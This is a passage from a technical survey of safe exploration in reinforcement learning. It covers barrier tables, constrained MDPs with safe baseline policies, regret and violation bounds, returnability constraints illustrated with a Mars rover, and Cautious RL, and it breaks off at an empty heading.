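*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of the method that also starts with all zeros, avoids some of these crashes by ending the episode as soon as the agent reaches a state where every action is flagged. In a simulator, the agent then crashes on the slope once instead of three times, but on real ice nobody can end the episode. A later paper by Castellano and colleagues gives the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which will hit the wall whatever it does. Even so, each damaging run flags at least one new pair, so there can be no more such runs than there are unsafe pairs.

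The theorem on detection time uses a quantity called the lag, L. It counts layers of doomed states: those where every action may cause damage at once, those where every action may lead into the first layer, and so on. If no possible transition has a probability below ρ, then

expected samples until the table is correct ≤ (L + 1) · (number of pairs / ρ) · log(number of pairs + 1)

For a grid with 400 pairs, ρ at 0.1 and a lag of 3, the bound is about 100,000 samples. A lag of 7 doubles the bound. To be 95 per cent sure of having finished, one needs about four times the bound. The proof treats each layer in turn as a bandit problem, and Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the result is loose. The same figure bounds the expected exposure, because the agent cannot take more unsafe actions than it takes actions in total.

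This compares well with learning about reward. The number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best return grows as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) for each pair, which is a hundred million when γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1. To learn the barrier, the algorithm only has to detect that damage is possible, not estimate how likely it is, so the number of samples grows as 1/ρ, and the advantage shrinks if the environment contains very rare transitions. The theorem assumes that the algorithm can draw its next sample from any unflagged pair, so it applies to a simulator or to an agent that can be placed in any state.

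Zero tolerance can also leave the agent with no actions to take. If every course of action carries some remote possibility of damage, the flags eventually cover the whole table. A single false damage report from a faulty sensor permanently flags a safe action, and that flag can spread backwards like any other.

### Two million episodes in a walled square

The agent can also pursue a task by keeping an ordinary Q-table and adding B to it. Flagged pairs then have a value of −∞, so the agent chooses only among the rest. Castellano and colleagues call this Assured Q-learning. Since the barrier does not depend on the reward, the agent can learn it once and use it for several tasks.

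In the 2020 paper, Castellano and colleagues tested this kind of learner in a small maze where bumping into a wall counted as damage. They trained 1,000 "assured" agents, which used the method, and 1,000 standard ones. Both kinds learned to reach the goal at about the same speed, but the assured agents' collisions levelled off while the standard agents kept hitting walls, even though each collision carried a reward of −∞. The standard agents chose a random action a tenth of the time, including actions they already knew to be bad. Resets were lenient, since the episode after a collision began in the square the agent had just left.

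The 2021 experiment used a simulated robot moving at 0.5 metres per second in a 5-by-5 square with an obstacle in the middle. Castellano and colleagues divided the robot's two position coordinates into 21 values each and its heading into 8, with 8 possible actions, giving 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot first learned the barrier over two million episodes. Each episode began in a random state and ended after 100 steps or a collision, and the robot picked randomly among the actions it still presumed safe. It then had to learn to drive to a target in another corner. The assured agent reached the target in all 100 test runs. A standard Q-learning agent reached it in 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes of training on the task, and in the same number after 50,000.

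The standard agent had no equivalent of those two million earlier episodes, so the comparison shows how useful a finished barrier is but leaves out the training needed to produce it. Each collision flags the state-action pair that caused it, so the rule allows up to 28,224 collisions in a table of this size. The assured agent also kept further from the obstacle than necessary. The coarse grid probably contributed, because a collision from one point in a cell flags the action for the whole cell.

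A neural network has no table entries to initialise to zero. For a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, Castellano and colleagues instead began by training a network on a small grid of known-safe state-action pairs near the upright position. Because this training included only safe examples, the network also started exploration with optimistic estimates. Across five random seeds, it had fewer failures during training than a safety critic with a discount factor of 0.9999.

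### When one damaging event is not conclusive

In the flawless setting, a single damage event shows that an action is unsafe, because safe actions never cause damage. If the designer tolerates a damage probability of up to 0.1 per pull, safe actions will sometimes cause damage, and removing each action after its first damage event would eventually remove most actions.

For the single-state case, Castellano and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, Abraham Wald's method for weighing evidence after every observation. The designer picks a maximum tolerated probability of damage, say 0.1, and a lower probability that is clearly acceptable, say 0.05. Each action's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely its observed results are under a damage probability of 0.1 than under 0.05. A damaging pull raises the score by 0.69 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.054. The agent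 removes the action when its score reaches log(1/α), where α is the accepted chance of discarding a safe action. If α is 0.05, removal takes at least five damaging pulls.

The agent then takes 145 to 180 pulls on average to discard an action with a damage probability just above 0.1. Those pulls cause 15 to 18 damaging events, where the flawless rule would have allowed one. If the lower probability is 0.08 instead of 0.05, the two hypotheses are harder to tell apart and discarding the action takes about 1,200 pulls. The agent also has a chance of up to 5 per cent of permanently discarding an action whose damage probability is 0.05 or less. That limit holds over an endless run, whereas the Q-table with a constant learning rate was certain to block such an action eventually. The test gives no guarantee for actions with damage probabilities between 0.05 and 0.1.

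Castellano and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 actions with damage probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. A larger α reduced the exposure, but the agent kept fewer of the safe actions.

For tasks with many states they relax the requirement differently, by allowing a fixed number of damaging events per episode. The agent treats its remaining budget as part of the state, and only an event that exceeds the budget counts as damage. This turns the problem back into the flawless one, with a larger table. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, avoid the larger table by computing the smallest budget that each pair requires:

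k(s, a) = largest value, over the possible next states s′, of [ 1 if the step may cause damage, otherwise 0, plus the smallest k(s′, a′) ]

The starting value matters mathematically because adding 1 to every entry of a correct table produces another table that satisfies the same equation. A calculation that starts too high can therefore settle on the wrong answer. Castellano and colleagues start with k = 0 everywhere and prove that repeated updating then reaches the true minimum. The calculation needs only the transition graph and a record of which steps may cause damage. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, about 1,430 samples of each pair are enough to record every outcome in a 400-pair grid with 95 per cent confidence.

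The paper contrasts a budget with the more usual limit on average damage. In its example, each move to the left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the episode. An agent with a budget of five goes left exactly five times. The best fixed policy with an average limit of five goes left with probability 5/6 each time and exceeds five units in about a third of episodes.

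### If the first damage is also the last

All these results assume that the agent survives damage, can resume from a suitable state, and keeps trying every action it has not ruled out. Without the last assumption, an unsafe action can stay in the candidate set forever, although it does no harm until the agent takes it.

The first assumption is the one that matters for irreversible harm. Suppose that damage destroys the agent in the ten-action example. If the agent chooses actions uniformly at random, the first damaging event comes after 16 pulls on average, and within 100 pulls with a probability of 99.8 per cent. The agent has then identified one unsafe action but cannot use the knowledge. The theorem's guarantee that every unsafe action is detected in finite expected time now implies that the agent is destroyed in finite expected time. This is a small-scale instance of the result that Cohen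 and colleagues proved for agents that never stop exploring.

The bound of three damaging events could still hold for a fleet that shares its data, though the fleet could lose three machines. That loss might be acceptable for cheap drones, but it isn't for a single surgical robot. Exposure doesn't capture this difference because it counts each pull of an unsafe action as one unit, whether the action would scratch the agent or wreck it.

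Plaut and colleagues measure performance by comparing the agent's total reward with what a mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an early wreck counts against the agent for the rest of the run. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and how often it asks the mentor for help both fall towards zero, provided that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

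### Learning the violations in a simulator first

Another way to make damage survivable is to let it happen in simulation. In 2025, Westley and Rens, in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, proposed a method called ViGIS, which works out the permitted actions before the agent starts on its task. One variant, ViGIS-P, calculates the probability that each action leads directly to a violation, using known transition probabilities. The other, ViGIS-L, learns a table V of violations by trial, starting each run in a random state:

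V(s, a) ← (1 − α) · V(s, a) + α · [ violation in s′ + η · (smallest V(s′, a′)) ]

Here α is again a learning rate, and η is a discount factor. During the task, the agent uses only actions whose entries are at or below a threshold.

Westley and Rens do not report the starting value of this table. It was probably zero, because their safest results use a threshold of zero. An entry that started higher would shrink by a constant fraction with each harmless visit and never reach zero, so no action would be permitted. If both values are zero, ViGIS-L acts much like the barrier learner, since one violation is enough to exclude an action. An action whose danger is missing from the simulator would also keep its entry of zero, and the agent would first encounter that danger in the real environment.

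Both variants, ViGIS-L and ViGIS-P, were tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which a taxi must avoid cliffs, crime, potholes and storms, and slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. ViGIS-L averaged 0.20 violations per trial and ViGIS-P 0.71, compared with about 1.51 for an older method that gives weight to the worst action available in the next state. Ordinary Q-learning earned far more reward than any of these three methods.

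All the violations by ViGIS-P occurred in two squares where even the safest moves had a 10 per cent chance of a violation. ViGIS-P looks only one step ahead, so it does not steer away from such squares, whereas ViGIS-L can learn to avoid them. In these results, when no action was permitted, the agent took the action with the highest expected reward. Taking the action with the lowest expected violation instead reduced violations, and standing still eliminated them, though the taxi then needs outside help to finish its journey.

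In a game where a robber must avoid a randomly moving guard, neither variant committed any violations. Westley and Rens replaced the tables with neural networks for the task of balancing a pole on a cart that must stay near the centre. On this task, ViGIS-L averaged 5.65 violations per trial and a standard agent averaged 7.92, but the standard agent earned slightly more reward after about 350 trials.

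## Visit counts and cost budgets: optimism about reward with pessimism about cost

An agent can tell untried actions from known dangers if it stores N(s, a), the number of times it has tried action a in state s, alongside its estimates. It can then use the count to set its assumptions about an untried state-action pair, regardless of the table's initial values. It can also be optimistic about the pair's reward and pessimistic about its cost by assuming that both are high.

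### Bonuses for untried actions

For reward alone, optimism works well because it makes the agent try every action that might still beat its best known option. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* gives the example of a single state with two actions that give rewards of 0.1 and 1. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. If both estimates start at zero, it picks its first action at random. The estimate for that action rises above zero, so the agent never tries the other one, and half of such agents receive 0.1 forever. If both estimates start at 5, the estimate for the first action falls after the agent tries it, and the agent moves on to the other.

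The usual measure of the loss is regret, the total reward by which the agent falls short of the best policy. An agent stuck on the 0.1 action has a regret of 900 after 1,000 rounds and 9,000 after 10,000. This regret is linear, so the average loss per round never falls. In efficient methods, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

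The method in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, called OPIQ, starts every value at zero and adds a bonus:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

C sets the size of the bonus, and M sets how fast it fades. With M at 2, the bonus is C before the first visit, a quarter of C after one visit and a hundredth of C after nine. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts H steps, setting C to H ensures that the agent never underestimates an untried pair. In the two-action example, with C at 1, suppose the agent tries the poor action first. It then values that action at 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 and the untried one at 1, so it switches.

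The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to value the next state in the update rule. Using it in the update draws the agent back to states where it has not yet tried every action. The tabular algorithm that OPIQ modifies starts each cell at H and gives the first visit a learning rate of 1, which erases the starting value. This is equivalent to a table of zeros with a bonus of H that disappears after one visit. OPIQ's regret is of the same order as that algorithm's as long as M is at least 1.

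The paper constructs simple tasks in which an agent with a pessimistic start incurs linear regret with high probability if it chooses actions by Q instead of Q⁺, which includes the bonus. The agent also adds a second bonus to the rewards it collects, and dropping that one can lead to linear regret too. The second bonus is not enough by itself, because it raises the estimates only of state-action pairs that the agent has already tried.

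A reward bonus for unvisited states would also lead the agent into each fatal state once. The agent therefore needs a separate estimate of danger, with a correction that makes it pessimistic about unvisited states.

### A budget for expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process gives each pair a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1 as well as a reward, and sets a budget τ for the episode. The agent looks for the policy that

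maximises: expected total reward over the H steps

subject to: expected total cost over the H steps ≤ τ

If entering an unsafe state incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else incurs a cost, then the expected cost is the risk of entering an unsafe state, and the budget is the risk threshold.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, plan with two corrected averages:

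planning reward = average reward seen + a · √(Z / max(N, 1))

planning cost = average cost seen + b · √(Z / max(N, 1))

Z is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the task and the number of episodes, and b is 1 + H × (number of states). b is so large because the margin on cost has to cover errors in the estimated transition probabilities as well as noise in the costs. The reward factor a is even larger because the cautious cost estimates exclude many good policies, and the extra optimism compensates for this.

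An untried pair has averages of zero, so its reward and cost estimates consist only of the corrections. It therefore looks extremely rewarding and far too costly. For ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode, a billion episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the cost margin of an untried pair is about 596, although the true cost of a step is never more than 1.

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) cap the margin for a step's cost at 1 and handle transition errors separately. An untried pair then has an estimated cost of exactly 1, as in a table with a pessimistic start, but the estimate falls differently. With 400 pairs, 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the margin stays at 1 for the first 72 visits and takes about 7,300 visits to fall to 0.1. Unlike Huh and Yang's Q-table, this method allows for lucky outcomes,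 and with high probability no pair's true cost ever exceeds its estimate.

### The baseline policy

In the first episode the agent has tried nothing, so every policy might cost up to H and none is certain to fit a smaller budget. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further knowledge, no algorithm can both keep to the budget in every episode and avoid linear regret, even in a task with one state. This agrees with the two-environment argument.

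The usual remedy is to start from a safe baseline policy. The designer knows its expected cost, which is strictly below the budget. The policy need not earn much reward. Stradi and colleagues point out that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint.

The gap between the budget and the baseline's cost, or slack, pays for exploration. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, the budget is 2 and the baseline costs 1. A new policy that runs through untried pairs at every step could cost 10. If the agent chooses between them at random at the start of the episode, it can give the new policy a probability of at most

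p = (budget − baseline cost) / (worst-case cost − baseline cost) = (2 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 1/9

The expected cost is then at most 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 10 = 2. As the agent gathers data, the worst-case cost falls and the permitted probability rises:

| Worst-case cost of new policy | Baseline costs 1 | Baseline costs 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 33% | 4.8% |
| 2.5 | 67% | 17% |
| 2 or less | 100% | 100% |

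S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, applies this rule in every episode. To find a promising policy, it subtracts the margin from the estimated costs, so that untried pairs appear to have zero cost. To decide how often it may run that policy, it adds the margin to the estimated costs instead.

Liu and colleagues run only the baseline until its estimated cost, including the margin, falls below the midpoint (1.5 in the example) between its true cost and the budget. The agent can then consider other policies. With the margins computed above, a baseline that always follows the same path would have to run about 142 million times to reach that point. The guarantee is valid, but a designer who followed the formula literally would have to wait that long for any exploration.

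### How regret depends on the slack

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, prove that their algorithm, DOPE+, never exceeds the budget in any episode, with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret after K episodes with S states and A actions is at most

(H / slack) · [ H^1.5 · S · √(A · K) + H⁴ · S³ · A / slack ]

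Cutting the slack from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the part that grows with K by ten. DOPE+ also starts by running only the baseline, for a number of episodes that grows as H³S²A / slack². For ten states, four actions and ten steps, that expression equals 400,000 with a slack of 1 and 40 million with a slack of 0.1.

DOPE+ improves on its predecessor, DOPE, by a factor of √H. Both keep an interval for each transition probability and add a margin to allow for errors within it. DOPE's margin assumes that an error at any step could add as much cost as a whole episode. Yu and colleagues use a smaller margin in DOPE+, because the costs within an episode can vary only by a limited amount in total. In a task with three states and 30 steps per episode, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither algorithm exceeded the budget.

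A designer with a poor baseline can do better by first looking for a safer one. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove the strongest result so far on how regret depends on slack. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, starts from a baseline with slack d and searches for a policy whose slack is close to ρ, the largest slack any policy achieves. It keeps an optimistic estimate of ρ and a pessimistic estimate of the current candidate's slack. When the pessimistic estimate reaches half the optimistic one, the candidate replaces the baseline. The agent stays within the budget during the search because it mixes candidates with the old baseline by the rule above.

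The regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) in the number of episodes T and the two slacks, d and ρ. With d at 0.1 and ρ at 1, the term that grows with T is a tenth of what it would be with the original baseline, and the search adds regret that does not grow with T. The result also covers rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. The regret bound for DOPE+ still grows slightly more slowly with episode length.

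Zuo and Stradi show that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, d and ρ, except by logarithmic factors. Part of the proof quantifies the two-environment argument. The two environments differ in which of two attractive actions is safe. A policy that is safe in both can give these actions a total probability of only about d/ρ. Each trial of one of these actions yields information in proportion to ρ², so an episode yields about dρ, and the agent needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the environments apart. Until then, it must rely mostly on the baseline.

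Outside the tabular setting, *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) proves zero violation for tasks with a linear structure. The agent falls back on the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

### Methods that overspend while they learn

An agent without a baseline can subtract the margin from its cost estimates and run the most promising policy. Untried pairs are then treated as having zero cost, as in a cost table initialised optimistically. Stradi and colleagues prove that both the regret and the total constraint violation of such an agent grow as √T, where T is the number of episodes. Running four times as many episodes therefore roughly doubles the total violation, so violations become smaller or rarer but need not stop.

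Some papers calculate total violation by adding up the differences between cost and budget over all episodes, so an episode under budget can cancel one over budget. Stradi and colleagues count only the excesses, arguing that a car that avoids a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. Liu and colleagues also have an algorithm that is given only the cost of some safe policy, not the policy itself. They prove that its total violation stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, but their total allows cancellation.

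With the stricter count, Stradi and colleagues keep violations below a fixed limit by first searching for a safe policy, which causes some violations, and then using that policy as the baseline. The limit scales as 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest attainable slack, so it is ten thousand times higher at ρ = 0.1 than at ρ = 1. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise confines violations to an initial phase that finds a safe policy, and proves that none occur afterwards.

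Costs can also cancel within an episode, when a low-cost step offsets a high-cost one. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) rule this out by limiting the mean cost of every step. They assume that a safe policy exists but not that the agent knows it, so the agent exceeds the limit while it learns. The total excess grows at worst as the square root of the number of episodes, and much more slowly if every action that exceeds the limit does so by a clear margin.

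### SWEET: a uniform guess that does no harm

A planning agent needs transition probabilities even for state-action pairs it has not tried, and a wrong guess might make a fatal action look harmless. The tabular SWEET algorithm in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) explores without a reward and is given the costs and a baseline policy. Until the agent has tried a pair at least twice, SWEET assigns equal probability to all S possible next states.

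Suppose that there are ten states and that an untried action always leads to the one costly state. The guess puts the probability at 10 per cent when it is really 100. The agent is still safe, because SWEET permits a policy π only if

estimated cost of π + U(π) ≤ τ

where U(π) is an upper bound on how far the estimate can be wrong. It is four times the square root of the uncertainty that the agent expects to meet during the episode. The uncertainty of a pair is proportional to 1/N, and SWEET caps the total at 1. An untried pair reaches the cap alone. A policy that takes an untried action with estimated probability q therefore has a U of at least 4√q. Huang and colleagues scale the costs so that no episode can cost more than 1. With a budget of 0.2, the agent may then take an untried action with an estimated probability of at most 1 in 400, whatever the guess about where the action leads.

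SWEET runs the permitted policy with the largest U. U depends on the visit counts, so SWEET, unlike Huh and Yang's exploratory policy, stops favouring a dangerous action once it has enough data on it.

The title's claim of "nearly no additional" samples is true only up to factors that depend on slack. When the agent needs to be safe only while exploring, the number of episodes grows as one over the square of the largest attainable slack, which is a factor of 100 if that slack is 0.1.

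### SOOPER: handing over in mid-episode

S-OPS selects a policy at the start of each episode, while SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, selects again at every step. SOOPER handles continuous states and uses neural networks instead of tables. The safe policy it starts from, called the prior, is cautious and comes from a simulator or recorded data.

Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior takes over. Ignoring discounting, with a budget of 2 and 0.5 already incurred, the agent may take an action with an estimated remaining cost of 1.2 but not one with 1.6. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model of the environment is uncertain, which serves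 the same purpose as the margin for low visit counts.

The agent improves its own policy inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends where the prior would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have collected from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover wherever it can safely collect more. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages exploration, which widens the set of policies the agent can recognise as safe.

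SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five simulated tasks, where priors were trained under altered dynamics and the agent then learned under the true ones. It was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the prior's reward and kept to the constraint throughout. The car results are averages over few runs, but they come from a physical machine, where a tabular method with the margins above would hardly have left its baseline.

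### If the baseline is not safe

All the zero-violation proofs assume that the baseline is safe. Suppose the budget is 2 and the designer believes the baseline's cost is 1, but it is really 3. S-OPS initially runs the baseline in eight of nine episodes, so the expected cost is at least 2.67, even if the new policy has zero cost, and could be as high as 3.78.

The result depends on the algorithm. In S-OPS, the baseline's cost is a fixed input that the data never correct, but the agent uses the baseline less as it finds policies that it can certify from its own data. DOPE+ would overspend in every episode of its baseline-only phase. The rule of Liu and colleagues does worst, because it lets the agent leave the baseline only when the baseline's estimated cost has fallen below 1.5, which will almost certainly never happen for a policy that costs 3. The agent would keep running the unsafe policy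 indefinitely, even though its own data showed the overspending. SWEET has a similar condition and the same problem.

Overestimating the baseline's cost does little harm. Zuo and Stradi require only an upper bound on that cost, and a bound that is too high just makes the agent explore less.

SOOPER's safety theorem relies on a stronger assumption about the prior, that from every state it incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. The agent may hand control to the prior in states the prior would never have reached by itself, such as close to an obstacle at high speed. If the prior has no good response there, SOOPER has no other fallback.

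### Averages and single disasters

Even with a safe baseline, "zero violation" means only that the expected cost stays within the budget. In the worked example, the new policy might incur a cost of 10 whenever the agent runs it, so one episode in nine could incur five times the budget without counting as a violation.

The same holds for the final policy. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred complies. Over 1,000 episodes it will crash about ten times. It would fail Roderick and colleagues' criterion, which limits the chance of any dangerous action over the whole run. The step-wise limits of Zuo and colleagues do not prevent this, because they apply to the mean cost of a step, which is low for an action with a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

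A designer who wants no crashes at all also cannot set the budget to zero, because the baseline must cost strictly less than the budget and costs are never negative. As the budget approaches zero, the slack does too, and the regret bounds grow without limit.

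## Requiring a way back when transitions are uncertain

Risk estimates and cost budgets protect an agent only from states that the designer has marked as unsafe or costly. Suppose a rover can drive down a drop of any height but can climb only one level at a time. It stands at height 3, beside a square of height 1 whose other neighbours are also at height 3. If the rover entered the low square, it could not climb back out. But nothing there damages the rover, so entering has zero cost and zero risk, and a risk threshold or a cost budget would allow it even if the estimates were perfectly accurate.

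A trap is a state from which the agent has no safe way back. A designer can exclude traps by requiring returnability, which means that from any state the agent enters, some policy takes it back to the safe set without passing through an unsafe state. This also rules out ordinary accidents, since a wrecked machine cannot return. But the agent has to know the way back before it leaves the safe set, and that route often consists of state-action pairs it has never tried. For example, a rover can only practise climbing out of a low square of terrain after entering it.

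Most proofs about exploration exclude traps by assuming ergodicity, the requirement mentioned earlier that the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent can then simply favour whatever it has visited least. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that authors present this as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with Gaussian noise. An algorithm that expects Gaussian noise often fails only slightly on real noise, but one that expects an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically in a real one. (The word has another sense, found in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), where it describes reward processes.)

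*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) shows that standard optimistic methods depend on the assumption. They need a finite diameter, which is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, and a single trap makes it infinite. The paper's own algorithm can handle states that the agent can never reach, such as impossible combinations of position and speed. But it still assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes the rover's low square.

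### A minimum probability of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel give the agent a belief, which is a probability distribution over complete transition models. If an unseen square is equally likely to have any height from 1 to 5, each combination of heights on the map is one model. They also imagine that someone may recall the agent at any step, with probability 1 − γ. An outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

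average over the belief of [ probability of reaching home from wherever the recall finds the agent ] ≥ δ

The designer chooses the safety level δ. A level of 1 would rule out almost everything, because most environments contain some very unlikely sequence of events that breaks the machine.

The definition applies to whole policies, because labelling individual state-action pairs as safe or unsafe does not work. In one of the paper's examples, the same pair belongs both to a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and to one that always ends in a trap. The return policy must also be the same for every model. If only one of two roads home is passable and the agent does not know which, a way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of picking it.

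A planner that uses only the best single estimate of the transitions would greatly overestimate the chance of getting back. Suppose the rover can get home only over an unseen square, which it can climb for four of the five equally likely heights. Averaged over the belief, the climb has an 80 per cent chance of success. A planner using this average treats attempts as independent, so it calculates a 99.97 per cent chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. But the height of the square does not change between attempts. If the first attempt fails, so will the others, and the true chance of getting home is still 80 per cent.

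Checking the δ-safe condition exactly is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no efficient general method is known. The proof starts from a standard problem in that class: given a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false alternatives, decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies them all. Moldovan and Abbeel turn each clause into a stage on the way home, with three states that the agent can leave only if the matching alternative is true. The belief gives every assignment the same probability, so the agent has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

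### An average model with a penalty for doubt

Their practical algorithm replaces the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. It plans with the average model p after all, but deducts a penalty for each uncertain step:

σ(s, a) = sum over s′ of the average, under the belief, of min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))

The penalty is zero where all models in the belief agree, and it grows as they diverge. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the resulting value is never higher than the true probability of return under the belief, so any policy that passes the stricter test is δ-safe.

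For a move that either always works or never does, and works with probability q, the penalty is −2q(1 − q). For the rover's climb that is −0.32. If v is the estimated probability of getting home by trying repeatedly, then

v = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · v − 0.32

which gives v = 0.6. The unpenalised average gives 1 and the truth is 0.8, so the method doubles the probability of failure, from 0.2 to 0.4. This is what they observed: in a grid with this layout the explorer made the risky move at safety levels of 0.6 and below.

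After each step the agent updates its belief and plans again. It first computes the best return policy, then the outbound policy that collects the largest exploration bonus while meeting the safety constraint. The bonus can come from almost any existing exploration method.

The agent still needs a way to learn about a state-action pair before trying it, which Moldovan and Abbeel call critical for safety. In their grids, the agent sees the heights of all the surrounding squares, so it can distinguish, from one square away, two environments that would otherwise look the same.

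### Craters on Mars

On randomly generated grids of 100 to 1,600 squares, agents explored a larger share of the map with the safety constraint than without it, because unconstrained agents drove down cliffs and got stuck.

The larger test used real terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Its prior belief about the heights came from satellite measurements, and it updated that belief with its own sensors over 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel scored each explorer by how much it reduced entropy, or uncertainty about the terrain. The unconstrained explorer scored 3,214 before getting stuck in a crater. The constrained explorer scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Applying the 0.98 constraint to the average model did as badly as using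 no constraint.

Each score seems to come from a single simulated expedition, so the exact ratios mean little. The constraint slowed planning moderately, from about 1.6 seconds per step without it to about 5.9 seconds at the 0.98 level.

The safety level δ limits only the risk of a single plan, because the algorithm treats the rover's current position as the new home each time it plans. The total risk can therefore grow over successive plans, as it does under the per-step limits discussed earlier. With a 2 per cent chance of getting trapped at each step, the rover would have a 36 per cent chance of still being free after 50 steps. The doubled failure estimates leave some margin.

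The more recent *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) also requires a guaranteed way back, but it changes what is unknown to the agent. Transitions are random, and the agent already knows their probabilities.

### A pessimistic learner that guards an optimistic one

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) presents Cautious RL, a method that looks for danger only a few steps ahead and doesn't require a way back. It has two learners. The optimistic one uses Q-learning to find the policy most likely to complete the task. The pessimistic one estimates the transition probabilities from experience and restricts the actions available to the optimistic one.

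The agent can tell which states are unsafe only within a certain radius, such as two steps. For a look-ahead of H steps, the pessimistic learner computes

u_H(x) = 1 if x is visible and safe, otherwise 0

u_k(x) = smallest value, over actions a, of [ sum over x′ of P(x′ | x, a) · u_{k+1}(x′) ]

U(s, a) = 1 − sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · u_0(s′)

It forbids an action if U reaches a critical probability. The word "smallest" means the calculation assumes the agent will follow the action with the worst moves available. Suppose an action leads to a square beside a cliff, where the worst move goes over the edge with probability 0.85. With H at 1, U is 0.85, even though a sensible agent would step away from the cliff.

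Cautious RL does not test whether the rover can get back out of a state. If no unsafe state lies within range of the rover's low square, U is 0 and Cautious RL lets the rover drive in.

The agent relies on a prior for pairs it has not tried, but the description of this prior is awkward. The visit count of each pair starts at 1 and the count of each transition at 0. Taken literally, this gives every next state a probability of zero, so U is 1 and the agent may do nothing. But the designer also gives the algorithm a transition model, which presumably applies until the first visit. After that visit, the rule sets both counts to 2, so the agent expects the first outcome to recur every time.

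The region the agent may explore, which Hasanbeig and colleagues call the safe padding, grows with experience. On the first visit to a state, the agent may take only the action with the lowest U. As visits accumulate, it may choose among more of the actions below the critical probability, and the look-ahead shrinks from the full radius to one step. These changes depend on visits to the state rather than to each state-action pair, so an action the agent has never tried can become available because it has tried the others often enough.

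In the first experiment, a robot had to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe squares on a 20-by-20 grid. On 15 per cent of its moves it slipped to a random neighbouring square or stayed put, but it started with the prior that it never slipped. Over 500 episodes, it entered an unsafe square in 36.48 per cent of episodes without the padding and in none with it. Learning took 170 episodes with the padding and 500 without. The worst-case assumption probably made up for the wrong prior, because it kept the robot away from edges no matter how well the robot expected to steer. Hasanbeig and colleagues set the critical probability to 0.82 to suit the grid's actual slipperiness, so the perfect safety record was partly due to knowing the environment in advance. They advise a conservative setting when the environment is unknown.

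The second experiment used the game Pacman, with four ghosts and more than 80,000 states. Over 20,000 episodes, the padding cut the share in which a ghost caught the agent from 52.69 to 10.77 per cent. Hasanbeig and colleagues also report that, without the padding, the agent needed 80,000 episodes to win for the first time. That is hard to reconcile with its success rate of 47.31 per cent over 20,000 episodes, unless those 20,000 came after the first win, which the researchers do not specify.

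### Later versions with explicit beliefs

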